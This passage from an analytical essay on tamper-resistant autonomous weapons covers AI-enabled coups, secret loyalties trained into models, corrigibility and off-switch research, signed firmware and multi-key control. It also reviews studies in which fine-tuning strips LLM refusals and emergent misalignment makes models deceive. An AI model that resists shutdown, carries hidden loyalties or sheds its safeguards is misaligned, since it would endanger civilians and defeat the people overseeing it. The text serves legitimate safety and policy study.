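| Ethical | The red robot's | Pointed to the right button if the red robot was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise left it alone |
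| Competitive | Its own | Went to the right button itself, whatever the red robot chose |
| Aggressive | The red robot's, with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong button if the red robot was heading for the right one, and otherwise did nothing |

Suppose the red robot is heading for the wrong button. Pointing to the correct button scores about 1 and doing nothing scores 0.08, so the ethical robot points. The minus sign changes these scores to about −1 and −0.08, so the aggressive robot does nothing.

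Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that a robot needs to know how people come to harm in order to protect them, and that anyone can exploit this knowledge to hurt people. They considered making each robot check its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed, but thought this was unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker. They still support building ethical robots, but they think engineering cannot prevent misuse and that legislation is needed.

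Their argument applies well to a weapon built like Arkin's ethical governor. Reversing one comparison in its collateral damage estimator would make the weapon pick the release point that does the most harm instead of the least. The governor's list of protected hospitals would be just as useful for targeting them.

The inference from toy robots to weapons has three gaps, though. Vanderelst and Winfield had the source code and permission to edit it, so they showed that the change is small, not that an outsider could make it. A trained model may also have no single line to reverse, since its dispositions are spread over millions of weights. Fine-tuning it with false labels could have a similar effect, however. Finally, the robots began as harmless helpers, while a weapon can already kill. Someone who wants to massacre civilians can use an ordinary bomb and a map. An ethical governor adds some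 danger by helping an attacker find the worst place to strike, but that danger would have to be large to outweigh the lives the governor saves when nobody has tampered with it.

Their server is also a worse idea for a weapon than for a household robot. If a drone shuts down whenever it can't reach the server, an enemy can easily disable it by jamming the link.

### When soldiers can no longer refuse

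Tampering matters most if the weapons can replace the people who might have stopped their owner. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how this protection could disappear, and Davidson discusses it at length with Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson and colleagues, like O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, worry that a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. He might demand this loyalty openly, by pushing the military to make its systems put his commands first. Or someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, which the military's tests would miss and which would show only during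 the coup. The force could be small, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other units did not intervene.

Simple arithmetic shows why replacing soldiers is so dangerous. Suppose a coup needs ten units, and each has a 70 percent chance of obeying. If the units decide independently:

chance that all ten obey = 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3 percent

If all ten units are drones running the same model, there is only one decision, and the chance that all ten obey is 70 percent. Real soldiers watch what other units do, so their decisions are not independent, and the true difference between soldiers and drones is probably smaller. Identical drones could also protect a country, because a model that reliably refused to take part would stop all ten units at once. That makes the model an extremely attractive target for tampering.

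Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train models not to help with coups, write the same rule into government contracts, and let independent experts search the models, their training data and the training code for secret loyalties. They also propose that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier, and that no single person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. If three suppliers' models each had a 70 percent chance of obeying an order to help with a coup, and those chances were independent, the chance that all three would obey would be 34 percent.

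Enforcement is the weak point, because a head of government who plans a coup controls many of the officials who would apply these rules and can call the restrictions a danger to national security. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" shows how hard it can be for a supplier to keep even an openly stated limit in a government contract. Safeguards should last longer when removing them requires the agreement of another branch of government or several companies, especially if they are in place before anyone wants a coup.

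Another objection is that "don't help with coups" is too vague a rule for a weapon. In a disputed election, both candidates may claim to be the lawful commander and call the other's orders a coup. A drone would then have to either refuse both, leaving the country undefended, or obey one and so choose the president. A narrower rule, such as never firing on people inside the country, would be safer, but it would need an exception for an invasion, and someone would have to decide when the exception applied.

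The danger of a human coup overlaps with the danger of an AI system seizing power for itself, which worries some people more. A leader who relies on AI to seize power must trust it when nobody else can check it, so the attempt could give a system with its own aims a chance to take power.

### Permanent or correctable values

An obvious defence against a tyrant is to build weapons whose values nobody can change. But this creates a dilemma:

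1. People will sometimes give a weapon the wrong values.
2. If nobody can change those values, the weapon keeps the mistake for as long as it is in service.
3. If the owner can change them, they restrain the owner only as long as the owner wants to be restrained.
4. Either nobody can change the values, or the owner can.
5. Therefore, the weapon either preserves its mistakes or fails to restrain its owner.

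People make mistakes, as with the simulated drone in *REBAR* that marked targets near bystanders. The harm from keeping a mistake depends on how long the weapon lasts. A naval gun may serve for thirty years, but small strike drones are used up quickly. If an army has 30,000 drones and uses 10,000 a month, it replaces them all in about three months, and any mistake in their permanent values disappears with them. The owner can give the next batch different values, so permanent values would not restrain a government for long. But a coup may be over in days, and a leader who had to wait three months for obedient drones would lose the advantage of surprise.

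The fourth premise is the one to reject, because an owner's power to change the values can depend on someone else's agreement. A parliament or a court could hold part of the authority, and one way to enforce this is to divide the keys that sign the software. Changes could also be delayed. If a higher casualty limit took effect only after thirty days and a legislative committee learned of it immediately, a government could still correct a bad limit, but could not secretly raise it on the morning of an attack.

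Neither arrangement fully removes the conflict. An update to counter new jamming can't wait thirty days, so the delay would have to apply to casualty limits and not to radio software. The two are easy to separate if the casualty limit is a number in a settings file. Separating safe changes from changes to values is harder in a recogniser, because the same retraining that helps it identify objects through smoke can also change how it classifies ambulances.

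Letting the owner make a weapon more cautious at any time, and requiring agreement only to make it less so, works for a single limit, but caution can also get people killed. A defensive drone that mistakes a missile launcher for a bus may let a city be hit, and correcting that error would need agreement because it will make the drone fire more often. An enemy with access to the software could also set every limit to zero without agreement and disarm the fleet.

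*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, describes a related problem. A machine that pursues a goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, because after the change it will no longer pursue the old one. The researchers want a machine that is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction. Such a machine would let its programmers shut it down, avoid deceiving them, keep its safety mechanisms working, and make any machine it builds corrigible too.

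One idea the paper examines is to reward the machine for shutting down. If the machine expects a score of 10 from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, it has a reason to stop people from pressing its off switch. Adding 8 to the score for shutting down makes it indifferent between the two. But an indifferent machine has no reason to repair the switch if it breaks. None of the proposals the paper considers meets all its requirements.

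*The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, takes a different approach and makes the machine uncertain about what its owner wants. Let U be the value of an action to the owner, which the owner knows and the machine does not:

- value of acting at once = E[U]
- value of switching off = 0
- value of letting the owner decide = E[max(U, 0)]

Suppose an attack is equally likely to be worth 40 or −60 to the owner. On average, attacking at once is worth −10, while letting the owner decide is worth 20, because the owner allows the attack if it is good and stops it if it is bad. If the owner never makes mistakes, letting the owner decide is never worse than the alternatives, so the machine has no reason to disable its off switch.

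This is reassuring only if the owner is the right person to obey, because U measures what the attack is worth to the owner, and the villagers' lives count only if the owner cares about them. A weapon that accepts every correction from a president would be ideal for a president planning a coup. Research on corrigibility mostly asks how to make a machine accept correction from its programmers or operators. A theory of tampering must also specify who may correct the machine and by what procedure.

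A partial answer is to distinguish refusing an order from resisting a change. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct or retrain it, but also to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, much as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused. A weapon built this way could refuse to fire on protesters and still let engineers replace its software. A leader could then order the engineers to retrain it until it obeyed. But he would need willing engineers and time to update the fleet, and the retraining would give others a chance to discover his plan before any weapon fired.

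## Physical locks, signed software and divided authority

Many American nuclear weapons have permissive action links, locks that prevent an explosion until somebody enters the right code. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists four groups the locks should stop: enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and America's allies.

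The United States first wanted locks on its nuclear weapons because it worried about allies. By the early 1960s it had weapons at bases across Europe, some within reach of allied crews who might have used them without Washington's consent. In 1962 President Kennedy signed an order titled "Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO", which Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160* reproduces. With the locks in place, an ally that had both the aircraft and the bomb would still need a code from Washington. The locks are also hard to bypass. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who compared doing so to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end".

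The locks do not restrain whoever controls the codes, so a president who orders an unjust nuclear attack can supply the codes for it. The military may also prefer not to have a working lock. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years kept a similar code on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros because it feared delay in a war more than misuse. The Air Force denied this.

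research!rsc's *Permissive Access Links* (2008), a programmer's blog post about Bellovin's talk, raises the question of whether these locks hold lessons for other secure systems. One lesson does carry over to autonomous weapons, which is that a lock works best when removing it also breaks the weapon.

In other respects the comparison is imperfect. A nuclear lock controls only whether a bomb can explode, not where or whom it kills. An autonomous weapon needs protection for its casualty limit, its maps and perhaps millions of model weights. Soldiers guard nuclear weapons closely and engineers seldom alter them, whereas an army may update its drones every few weeks and lose thousands of them over enemy territory. A bomb without its code does nothing, which is easy to notice, but a drone with a slightly altered recogniser may work normally until it mistakes an ambulance for a target.

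### How a weapon can reject altered software

A tamper-resistant weapon is hard to change without authority, or it fails safely or leaves evidence when someone changes it. Suppose a contractor edits a drone's settings file to raise the limit on civilian deaths from 5 to 20. Several protections can work together to stop or expose him.

The protections start at the factory, where the maker writes a public key into a part of the drone's main chip that nobody can rewrite, so an intruder can't swap in a different key. Engineers call this part a hardware root of trust.

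When the drone starts up, the chip runs a short permanent program. The program computes the hash of the next piece of software, uses the public key to check its signature, and runs it only if the signature matches. That piece checks the next one, and so on, up to the recogniser, the settings and the map. The contractor's file has a new hash, so the old signature no longer matches and the drone does not arm. These checks have to include the settings file, or the drone would use the new limit.

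The drone also needs a version counter that can only go up. Without it, somebody could reinstall last year's software, which still has a genuine signature, and bring back its higher limit.

The start-up check gives the crew no proof of what the drone has loaded. Attestation does. The chip holds a private key of its own, different in every drone. Before launch, the crew's computer sends a fresh random number r, and the chip replies:

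answer = signature on (r, hashes of everything loaded)

The computer checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved ones. Because r is new each time, a recording of an earlier genuine answer will fail the check. This method suits a drone better than the server that Vanderelst and Winfield considered for their robots, because the crew can run the check before take-off over a cable, which the enemy cannot jam.

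The private key must stay secret even if the enemy captures the drone. Sensors can detect an opened case or an abnormal voltage or temperature, and trigger a circuit that erases the key. The army can also encrypt the recogniser and have the same circuit erase its decryption key. The Russian drone in which Ukrainian investigators found unencrypted recognition software evidently lacked this protection.

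Combat is rough, though, and sensors give false alarms. If one drone in a thousand wiped itself by mistake each month, a fleet of 30,000 would lose 30 a month. A military could accept that failure rate for cheap drones, but probably not for a ship's only defence against missiles.

Finally, a log records every update and who signed it. To make old entries hard to alter, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

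hash(n) = H(record n, hash(n−1))

Changing record 40 in the log changes its hash and every later hash. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the newest hash should go regularly to someone else, such as an inspector. A drone that explodes destroys its own log, so the ground station must keep a record of what each drone loaded. A log can help a court find out who approved a bad change, but it does not prevent the change.

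A weapon that keeps learning after launch is a problem for all these checks, because its weights change in flight and no longer match any approved hash. The simplest solution is to freeze the weights before launch and use the data the weapon records to train a later version, which engineers can test and sign.

### The ethical check and the operating system

These protections control which software runs, but they don't force every program to respect the casualty limit. Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord addressed this problem in a 2015 chapter, *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*. An operating system is the software that controls other programs' access to the hardware, which in an armed drone includes the motors, the camera and the weapon release.

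Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two futures. In one, engineers add ethical checks only to programs that look dangerous, and other programs can command the hardware directly. In the other, every command has to pass through an ethical layer in the operating system. They argue that ethical control would be dangerously brittle without this layer, because a single altered or overlooked program could bypass it.

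Suppose a drone has Arkin's governor, and a supplier adds a program for attacking enemy jammers. The new program might be able to bypass the governor and fire if the governor is just another program, but its commands have to pass through a governor that is part of the operating system.

This is a good argument. The design would also let engineers update the radio software overnight with few formalities, because that software cannot fire the weapon. They could keep the strict procedures for the small layer that controls firing.

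The ethical layer still depends on the recogniser to identify targets correctly. If somebody retrains the recogniser to label ambulances as troop carriers, the layer will permit attacks on ambulances even though nobody has altered the layer itself. Anyone who can replace the operating system can also replace the ethical layer, so the design needs the start-up check.

*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021), which cites the chapter, describes a simulation in which an AI system locks a gunman's weapon before he can kill anyone. Such a lock would depend on the AI's judgment of what the user is about to do, as well as on whether he has the code. But anyone who could alter that judgment would control the locks on every gun that used the system.

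### What American policy requires

The Department of Defense requires some tamper resistance but does not prescribe a design. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon's hardware and software to have, among other things, "System safety, anti-tamper mechanisms, and cybersecurity". How strong these must be depends on the harm that could result from a mistaken attack or from "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system".

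The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already required anti-tamper mechanisms, but it referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 wording is better because the contractor who edits one number interferes with the drone without taking control of it. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, notes that this version also added a requirement for technology that "relevant personnel" can audit and understand. He connects this requirement with deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain.

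For weapons outside the exempt classes, three senior officials must verify before development that the design includes anti-tamper mechanisms, and before fielding that engineers have built them. The deputy secretary can waive this review in an emergency. The weapon must still have the mechanisms, but the three officials no longer verify that it does.

The directive lists enemy cyber-attacks and infiltration of the supply chain among the possible causes of failure. A rogue technician would count as an unauthorised party, but a secretary of defense who orders a change through the proper channels would not, even if the order is illegal.

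*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a newer instruction, which took effect on September 8, on software that AI helps to write. A human must review and approve AI-generated changes to any function critical to safety or security. Developers must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. These records would help an investigator trace a bad change to its origin. But the approval rule, as Harper describes it, requires only "a human", and one person can make a mistake, take a bribe or give in to a threat.

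### Three signatures out of five

An obvious remedy is to require several people to approve any change to a weapon's values. A drone's chip could hold five public keys, for example, and the drone would accept a change only if at least three keyholders had signed it. The keyholders might be the defence minister, the head of the armed forces, a committee of the legislature, a judge and the manufacturer.

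Let each keyholder be corrupted, meaning willing to sign an illicit change, with probability 0.1, independently of the others. An illicit change passes if three, four or all five are corrupted:

- **Exactly three:** 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081
- **Exactly four:** 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
- **All five:** 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

The total is 0.00856, or about 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single keyholder. The 10 in the first line is the number of ways to choose three people from five.

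Requiring more signatures makes corruption less likely to succeed, but also makes a good change easier to block. Even if every keyholder is honest, each might have, say, a 10 percent chance of being dead, ill or out of reach when the army needs a signature.

| Signatures required | Chance an illicit change passes | Chance a legitimate change fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
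| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Three is a sensible compromise if both kinds of failure are equally bad.

Another method is to split one private key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it. Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme does this with a parabola, which takes three points to determine. The designer hides the key as the height at which the parabola crosses the vertical axis, and gives each keyholder a different point elsewhere on the curve. (The real scheme uses whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.) Separate signatures are probably better for weapons, because they show who approved the change and nobody has to assemble the complete key on one computer.

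These calculations assume that the five keyholders decide independently. If one government can dismiss, threaten or replace all of them, its decision is the only one that matters, and the chance that an illicit change it wants will pass rises from 0.9 percent to 100 percent.

Partial control is also dangerous. If the government controls one keyholder, it needs two of the other four, and the chance of getting them is about 5 percent. If it controls two, it needs only one of the other three, and the chance of getting one is 27 percent. If it controls three, it needs nobody else.

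Adding keyholders does little to help if a ruler might capture the whole group. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of that, and that otherwise each keyholder independently has a 10 percent chance of approving an illicit change. If three of five signatures are required, an illicit change passes with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8 percent. Requiring four of seven lowers this only to about 5.3 percent. It would be more useful to have different bodies appoint the keyholders and to ensure that no single person can remove them.

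The three American officials who review autonomous weapons all work in the Department of Defense and serve under the same president. Two are under secretaries of defense, and the third is the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Requiring all three to agree is a good safeguard against one careless or corrupt official, but a weak one against the president.

### Making it easier to lower a limit than to raise it

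If a weapon starts killing the wrong people, more could die during the wait for three signatures. One solution is to require three signatures to raise the limit on civilian deaths but only two to lower it.

The drone must be able to detect whether a change makes its rules stricter. This is easy for a number, since a casualty limit of 3 is stricter than 5. A new map is stricter if its permitted area lies entirely inside the old one, and a new list of protected sites is stricter if it contains every site on the old list and some others. A retrained recogniser can't be ranked this way, because it may be less likely to mistake a bus for a target but more likely to mistake an ambulance for one, so it should always need three signatures.

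Lowering the limit takes only two signatures, which makes it easier to abuse than raising it. There is an 8.1 percent chance that enough keyholders are corrupted to disarm the fleet by setting the limit to zero, compared with 41 percent if one signature were enough. Raising the limit again would take three signatures.

Time limits would reduce this danger. A reduction signed by two keyholders could lapse after 72 hours, returning the drone to the last limit that three keyholders approved. Any extension should need a third signature, so that two corrupted keyholders could not renew the reduction themselves. The enemy would then gain at most three days, during which the honest keyholders could investigate. That might still be too long in a fast war, so a navy might reasonably leave its missile defences out of the arrangement.

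### An owner with the factory and the keys

None of these protections can restrain an owner who has the hardware, the factory and all the keys. Such an owner can build new weapons with different public keys, sign any software for them and write its own list of approved hashes. The new weapons would pass every check because the owner supplied everything they are checked against. Similarly, no permissive action link could stop the United States from building a nuclear weapon without one.

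Tamper resistance is therefore much better at stopping other people than at stopping the owner. It can restrain a foreign buyer who depends on the seller's factory and keys, or a faction that has seized a barracks but not the signing keys, but it mostly just delays the government itself.

That time can still be valuable. Suppose a ruler wants to replace the locked computers in 30,000 drones, and each replacement takes a technician one hour. A hundred technicians working ten hours a day would need 30 days, and any of them could refuse or warn somebody. Their ability to do so illustrates why Vanderelst and Winfield wrote that we need ethical roboticists at least as much as ethical robots.

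The delay is longer if no single body owns the whole system. A legislature could require that an independent company make the chips, that each chip carry all five public keys, and that the army buy only armed drones containing these chips. A government could break that law, but it would need the chip company's help or a new supplier. This protection is weakest where the state owns the arms industry and controls the courts.

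### Signatures that must last for decades

A naval gun that enters service in 2027 may still be in use in 2057, with the public key and signature method installed at the factory. If somebody discovers in 2040 how to forge that type of signature, an attacker will not need to steal a key or corrupt a keyholder. Requiring signatures from three of five keyholders would not help if they all used the same method, because the attacker could forge all three.

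On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not named the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods, so the public cannot tell whether any weapon's software signatures rely on them. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public.

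The announcement matters because replacing a signature method inside a weapon can be very hard. Three days earlier, the NSA (2026), the American agency that secures the government's most sensitive networks, had urged network owners to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. These methods should resist attacks by future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The agency singled out hardware roots of trust and the signatures on firmware, the built-in software that runs a device, because engineers may be unable to update them after the government buys the equipment. It warned that buying equipment without the new protections could mean costly hardware replacement later.

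*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. A presidential order has also moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030. The change is harder for weapons already in service. A strike drone that lasts three months will be gone before the deadline, but a ship's gun may still be in use and need a new chip.

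The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced do not affect the new standards from NIST, the American standards agency. But a few days earlier, Anthropic had raised some doubt about those standards by publishing an unrelated quantum attack on problems involving module lattices. Two of the standards, including a signature standard called ML-DSA, are based on module lattices. Otto links the NSA's warning to this attack, but Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the agency was referring to the weaknesses they announced.

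The lattice attack is far from practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, against the current standards, it needs vastly more computation than attacks that were already impossible to carry out. The attack matters because it shows that larger keys would add less security than cryptographers had believed. The group expects the attack to improve but does not know whether it will ever threaten the standards. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) also concluded that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

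Newer signature methods can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model in July to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. No systems in use were affected, but an army that had adopted HAWK early for a weapon meant to last thirty years would already have had to consider replacing the scheme.

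The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends continuing the move to the new standards, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. A weapon could require both an ML-DSA signature and a hash-based signature, a type NIST has also standardised, for every approval. An attacker would have to break both. Using both takes more memory and processing, which matters more for a tiny drone than for a ship.

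A replaceable scheme is harder to protect from tampering, because a way to install a new signature method is also a way to install new keys, and whoever controls the keys can change everything else. Replacing the method should therefore require at least as many signatures as raising the casualty limit.

The signature method must also be replaced before an attacker can forge the old signatures. After that, the weapon cannot distinguish a genuine replacement from a false one, and somebody would have to take the weapon out of service and replace the chip by hand, watched by people the keyholders trust.

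## Trained values that resist later change

Signed software and locked chips protect a model only on the machines that contain them. Somebody who copies the weights to an ordinary computer can retrain them there. They would still need a valid signature to load the altered copy into the original drone, but the owner has the keys to sign it, and a thief can use a different drone. Researchers have therefore tried to make the weights themselves hard to retrain.

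### No single line to guard

An intruder who reaches a drone's settings file can change the limit on civilian deaths in seconds, but an engineer can read the file and change the limit back just as quickly. A recognition model's tendency to spare ambulances isn't stored in one place where someone could read or edit it, because it depends on many weights that also help the model recognise other things.

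A tamperer can change a trained value without finding it in the model, because whoever runs the training decides what counts as an error. Retraining also takes much less computation than building the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their longest attempts to retrain those models used 305 million tokens, about 0.06 percent as many, and took 17 hours on two chips.

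Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model. Anthropic argued in July 2026 that such models are very difficult to guard or monitor, and that nobody can withdraw them after release. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest here, but it opposes banning open-weight models and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It worries more that an authoritarian state will train a powerful model in secret and give it to the army for use in drones. Tamper-resistant training would not help against that, because the state would choose the model's values from the start.

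Some developers deliberately build military models that refuse less, as the title of *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) indicates.

### Training against simulated attacks

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues tried to make a model resist tampering by simulating it during training. They used a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

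1. They gave the model an ordinary safeguard, such as training it to fail questions about dangerous biology.
2. They retrained a copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might. (A step is one round of adjustments to the weights.)
3. They measured how much of the safeguard the copy had lost, and adjusted the original so that later copies would lose less.
4. In the same adjustment, they penalised any loss of ordinary ability, since a model can easily become safe by becoming useless.

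They repeated this up to 750 times, trying to make the following total as small as possible:

total = a × (failure of the safeguard after a simulated attack) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)

For biology they set a to 4 and b to 1. They then attacked the finished model, usually for 500 steps, in ways that were mostly not used in its training.

| | Ordinary model | Protected model |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity questions answered correctly after attacks (guessing gives 25%) | 70.5% | 35.2% |
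| Harmful requests that succeeded after attacks | 72.5% | 63.9% |

For knowledge, the protection removed about 78 percent of the model's advantage over guessing. Accuracy was 35.2 percent with the protection and 70.5 percent without it, and guessing would score 25 percent. For refusals, the protection reduced successful requests by only 12 percent. The biology safeguard also lowered accuracy on unrelated questions from 67.3 to 54.7 percent.

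In a later and harsher test, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with 1 for full and convincing compliance, and counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90 percent of its score on a general test. Every model, including five with built-in defences, exceeded 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The model that used Tamirisa's method resisted tampering slightly better than the undefended version, but before any attack it scored only 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended version.

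Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Most of the models were small, but the results were no better in early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights.

Retraining for harmless purposes also weakened the safeguards. An army could therefore damage a model's restraint by accident while teaching it something useful, so the army should retest that restraint after every update.

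The defences worked better against a deliberately weak attack that used little training and only 2 percent harmful data. One defence reduced a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but reduced a Llama model's only from 0.56 to 0.41. An enemy who slips a few false scenes into an army's training data is more like this weak attacker than like someone who has stolen the model's weights. Such defences might therefore be worth having against that enemy, even though they fail against the thief.

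### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning about biological weapons, rather than training them to withhold what they had learned. They filtered the training text, then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights.

A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words. These documents made up about 8 percent of the main collection. The strictest version of the filter discarded all of them. In another version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents for the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

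The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on biology texts, more than ten times as many as the earlier defences. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in a document. No defence the researchers tested withstood every combination of attacks.

The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands. They think the real obstacle may be finding good material to train on. The biology texts they used were only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, yet they came from a collection that cost over $200,000 to make, which also covers chemical security and computer security.

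Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for propensities, such as using toxic language, complying with harmful requests or following a particular set of principles. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a few documents, while a model can pick up a propensity without any precise knowledge. Their hypothesis fits Tamirisa's results, in which knowledge was also much easier to protect than refusals.

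### What carries over to a weapon

This is a problem for weapons. A chatbot can do its job without knowing how to make a pathogen, but an armed drone has to know how to attack. It also has to recognize ambulances to spare them. That leaves only its judgment about when to attack to protect, which is a propensity, and these methods protect propensities least well.

Filtering the training data might still help when a weapon has a narrow job. A naval gun that fires only at missiles does not need to recognise people, so its makers could leave pictures of people out of the data. But someone who wanted to retrain the gun could find millions of such pictures for free. Filtering probably works better against the development of biological weapons, because the knowledge it removes is scarce.

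Another difference is the size of the model. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that attackers won't spend a large part of what the original training cost, because at that point they could train their own model without safeguards. This is reasonable for a large language model, but much less so for a drone's recogniser with a few million weights, which a competent team could replace. Tamper-resistant training is therefore of little use for small recognisers, and matters mainly for weapons that depend on a large model their attackers could not build.

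The benchmarks also count an attack as successful only if the model stays useful. But an enemy may be just as satisfied with disabling a drone, which he could do by retraining its model if retraining makes the model useless.

A newer method might suit exports. Anthropic describes the method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) as a way to confine dual-use knowledge to particular modules of a language model, which people can switch on or off. A seller could perhaps remove a module before delivery instead of relying on the model to refuse. But this again controls what a model knows. If the buyer needs the module to fight, the seller has to include it, and the buyer can then use it against anyone.

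Any limit on a weapon that people can write down as a rule makes more sense outside the model's weights, in signed settings or a small layer of the operating system. Training is still necessary for judgments nobody can write down as rules, such as whether a man with a raised arm is surrendering, and those judgments will remain the easiest part of the weapon to corrupt without leaving an obvious trace.

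### Changing one value can change others

A state that owns a model may want to edit just one of its values, but training a model on one narrow behavior can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, in an experiment described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples in which an assistant responds to programming requests with insecure code and gives no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

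The most systematic measurement so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They retrained eight open-weight models on each of thirteen narrow sets of bad examples, and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour on other subjects. If r is how often a model showed a behaviour before retraining and r′ is how often it did so afterwards, then:

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

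A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now behaves badly every time. The results varied enormously.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Deception shifted the most for nine of the thirteen sets of examples, but it was already common before the retraining. If a model already deceived in 60 percent of the tests, a shift of 0.425 would raise that to 77 percent.

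The results at both ends of the table call for some caution. Ministral also lost ability, which may account for part of its score. Qwen's apparent immunity may be a side effect of its design, because the retraining method left parts of 48 of its 64 layers unchanged. Domingues and colleagues also ran each combination only once.

Other researchers doubt that the effect is as dramatic as it first seemed. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found that it depends heavily on superficial features of the training examples. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that it is predictable, because the retrained models gave worse answers to test questions that were closer to the retraining examples, as measured inside the original model (average correlation between distance and bad behaviour −0.73). They also found no general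 "evil" direction shared by all the retrained models.

This makes the effect easier to understand, but it is still nearly as worrying for an army. Suppose a government retrains the language model in its command system to approve attacks on protesters. That decision is most similar to other decisions about whom to attack, so the retraining would probably do the most damage to the model's other targeting advice. The model might also begin to mislead the officers who read its reports.

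The government may not be able to get only the change it wants by training more carefully. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar result by varying the learning schedule, but found no strong run that learned the narrow lesson equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

A lawful change may be safer. For twelve of their thirteen sets of bad examples, Domingues and colleagues also retrained the models on good answers to the same requests, and almost nothing spread. The spread therefore seems to come from teaching a model to do something wrong, not from retraining itself. A higher casualty limit falls somewhere between the good and bad answers, and the experiments don't show how training a model to accept one would affect it.

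The side effects are not a reliable way to protect a country from its own government. They might make a corrupted model erratic enough for somebody to notice, but they might also be too small to see, as with Qwen. All these experiments also used language models. An image recogniser that has learned to label ambulances as troop carriers may also misjudge other white vans, but it won't start lying, as a language model might.

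### Repairs that hide the damage

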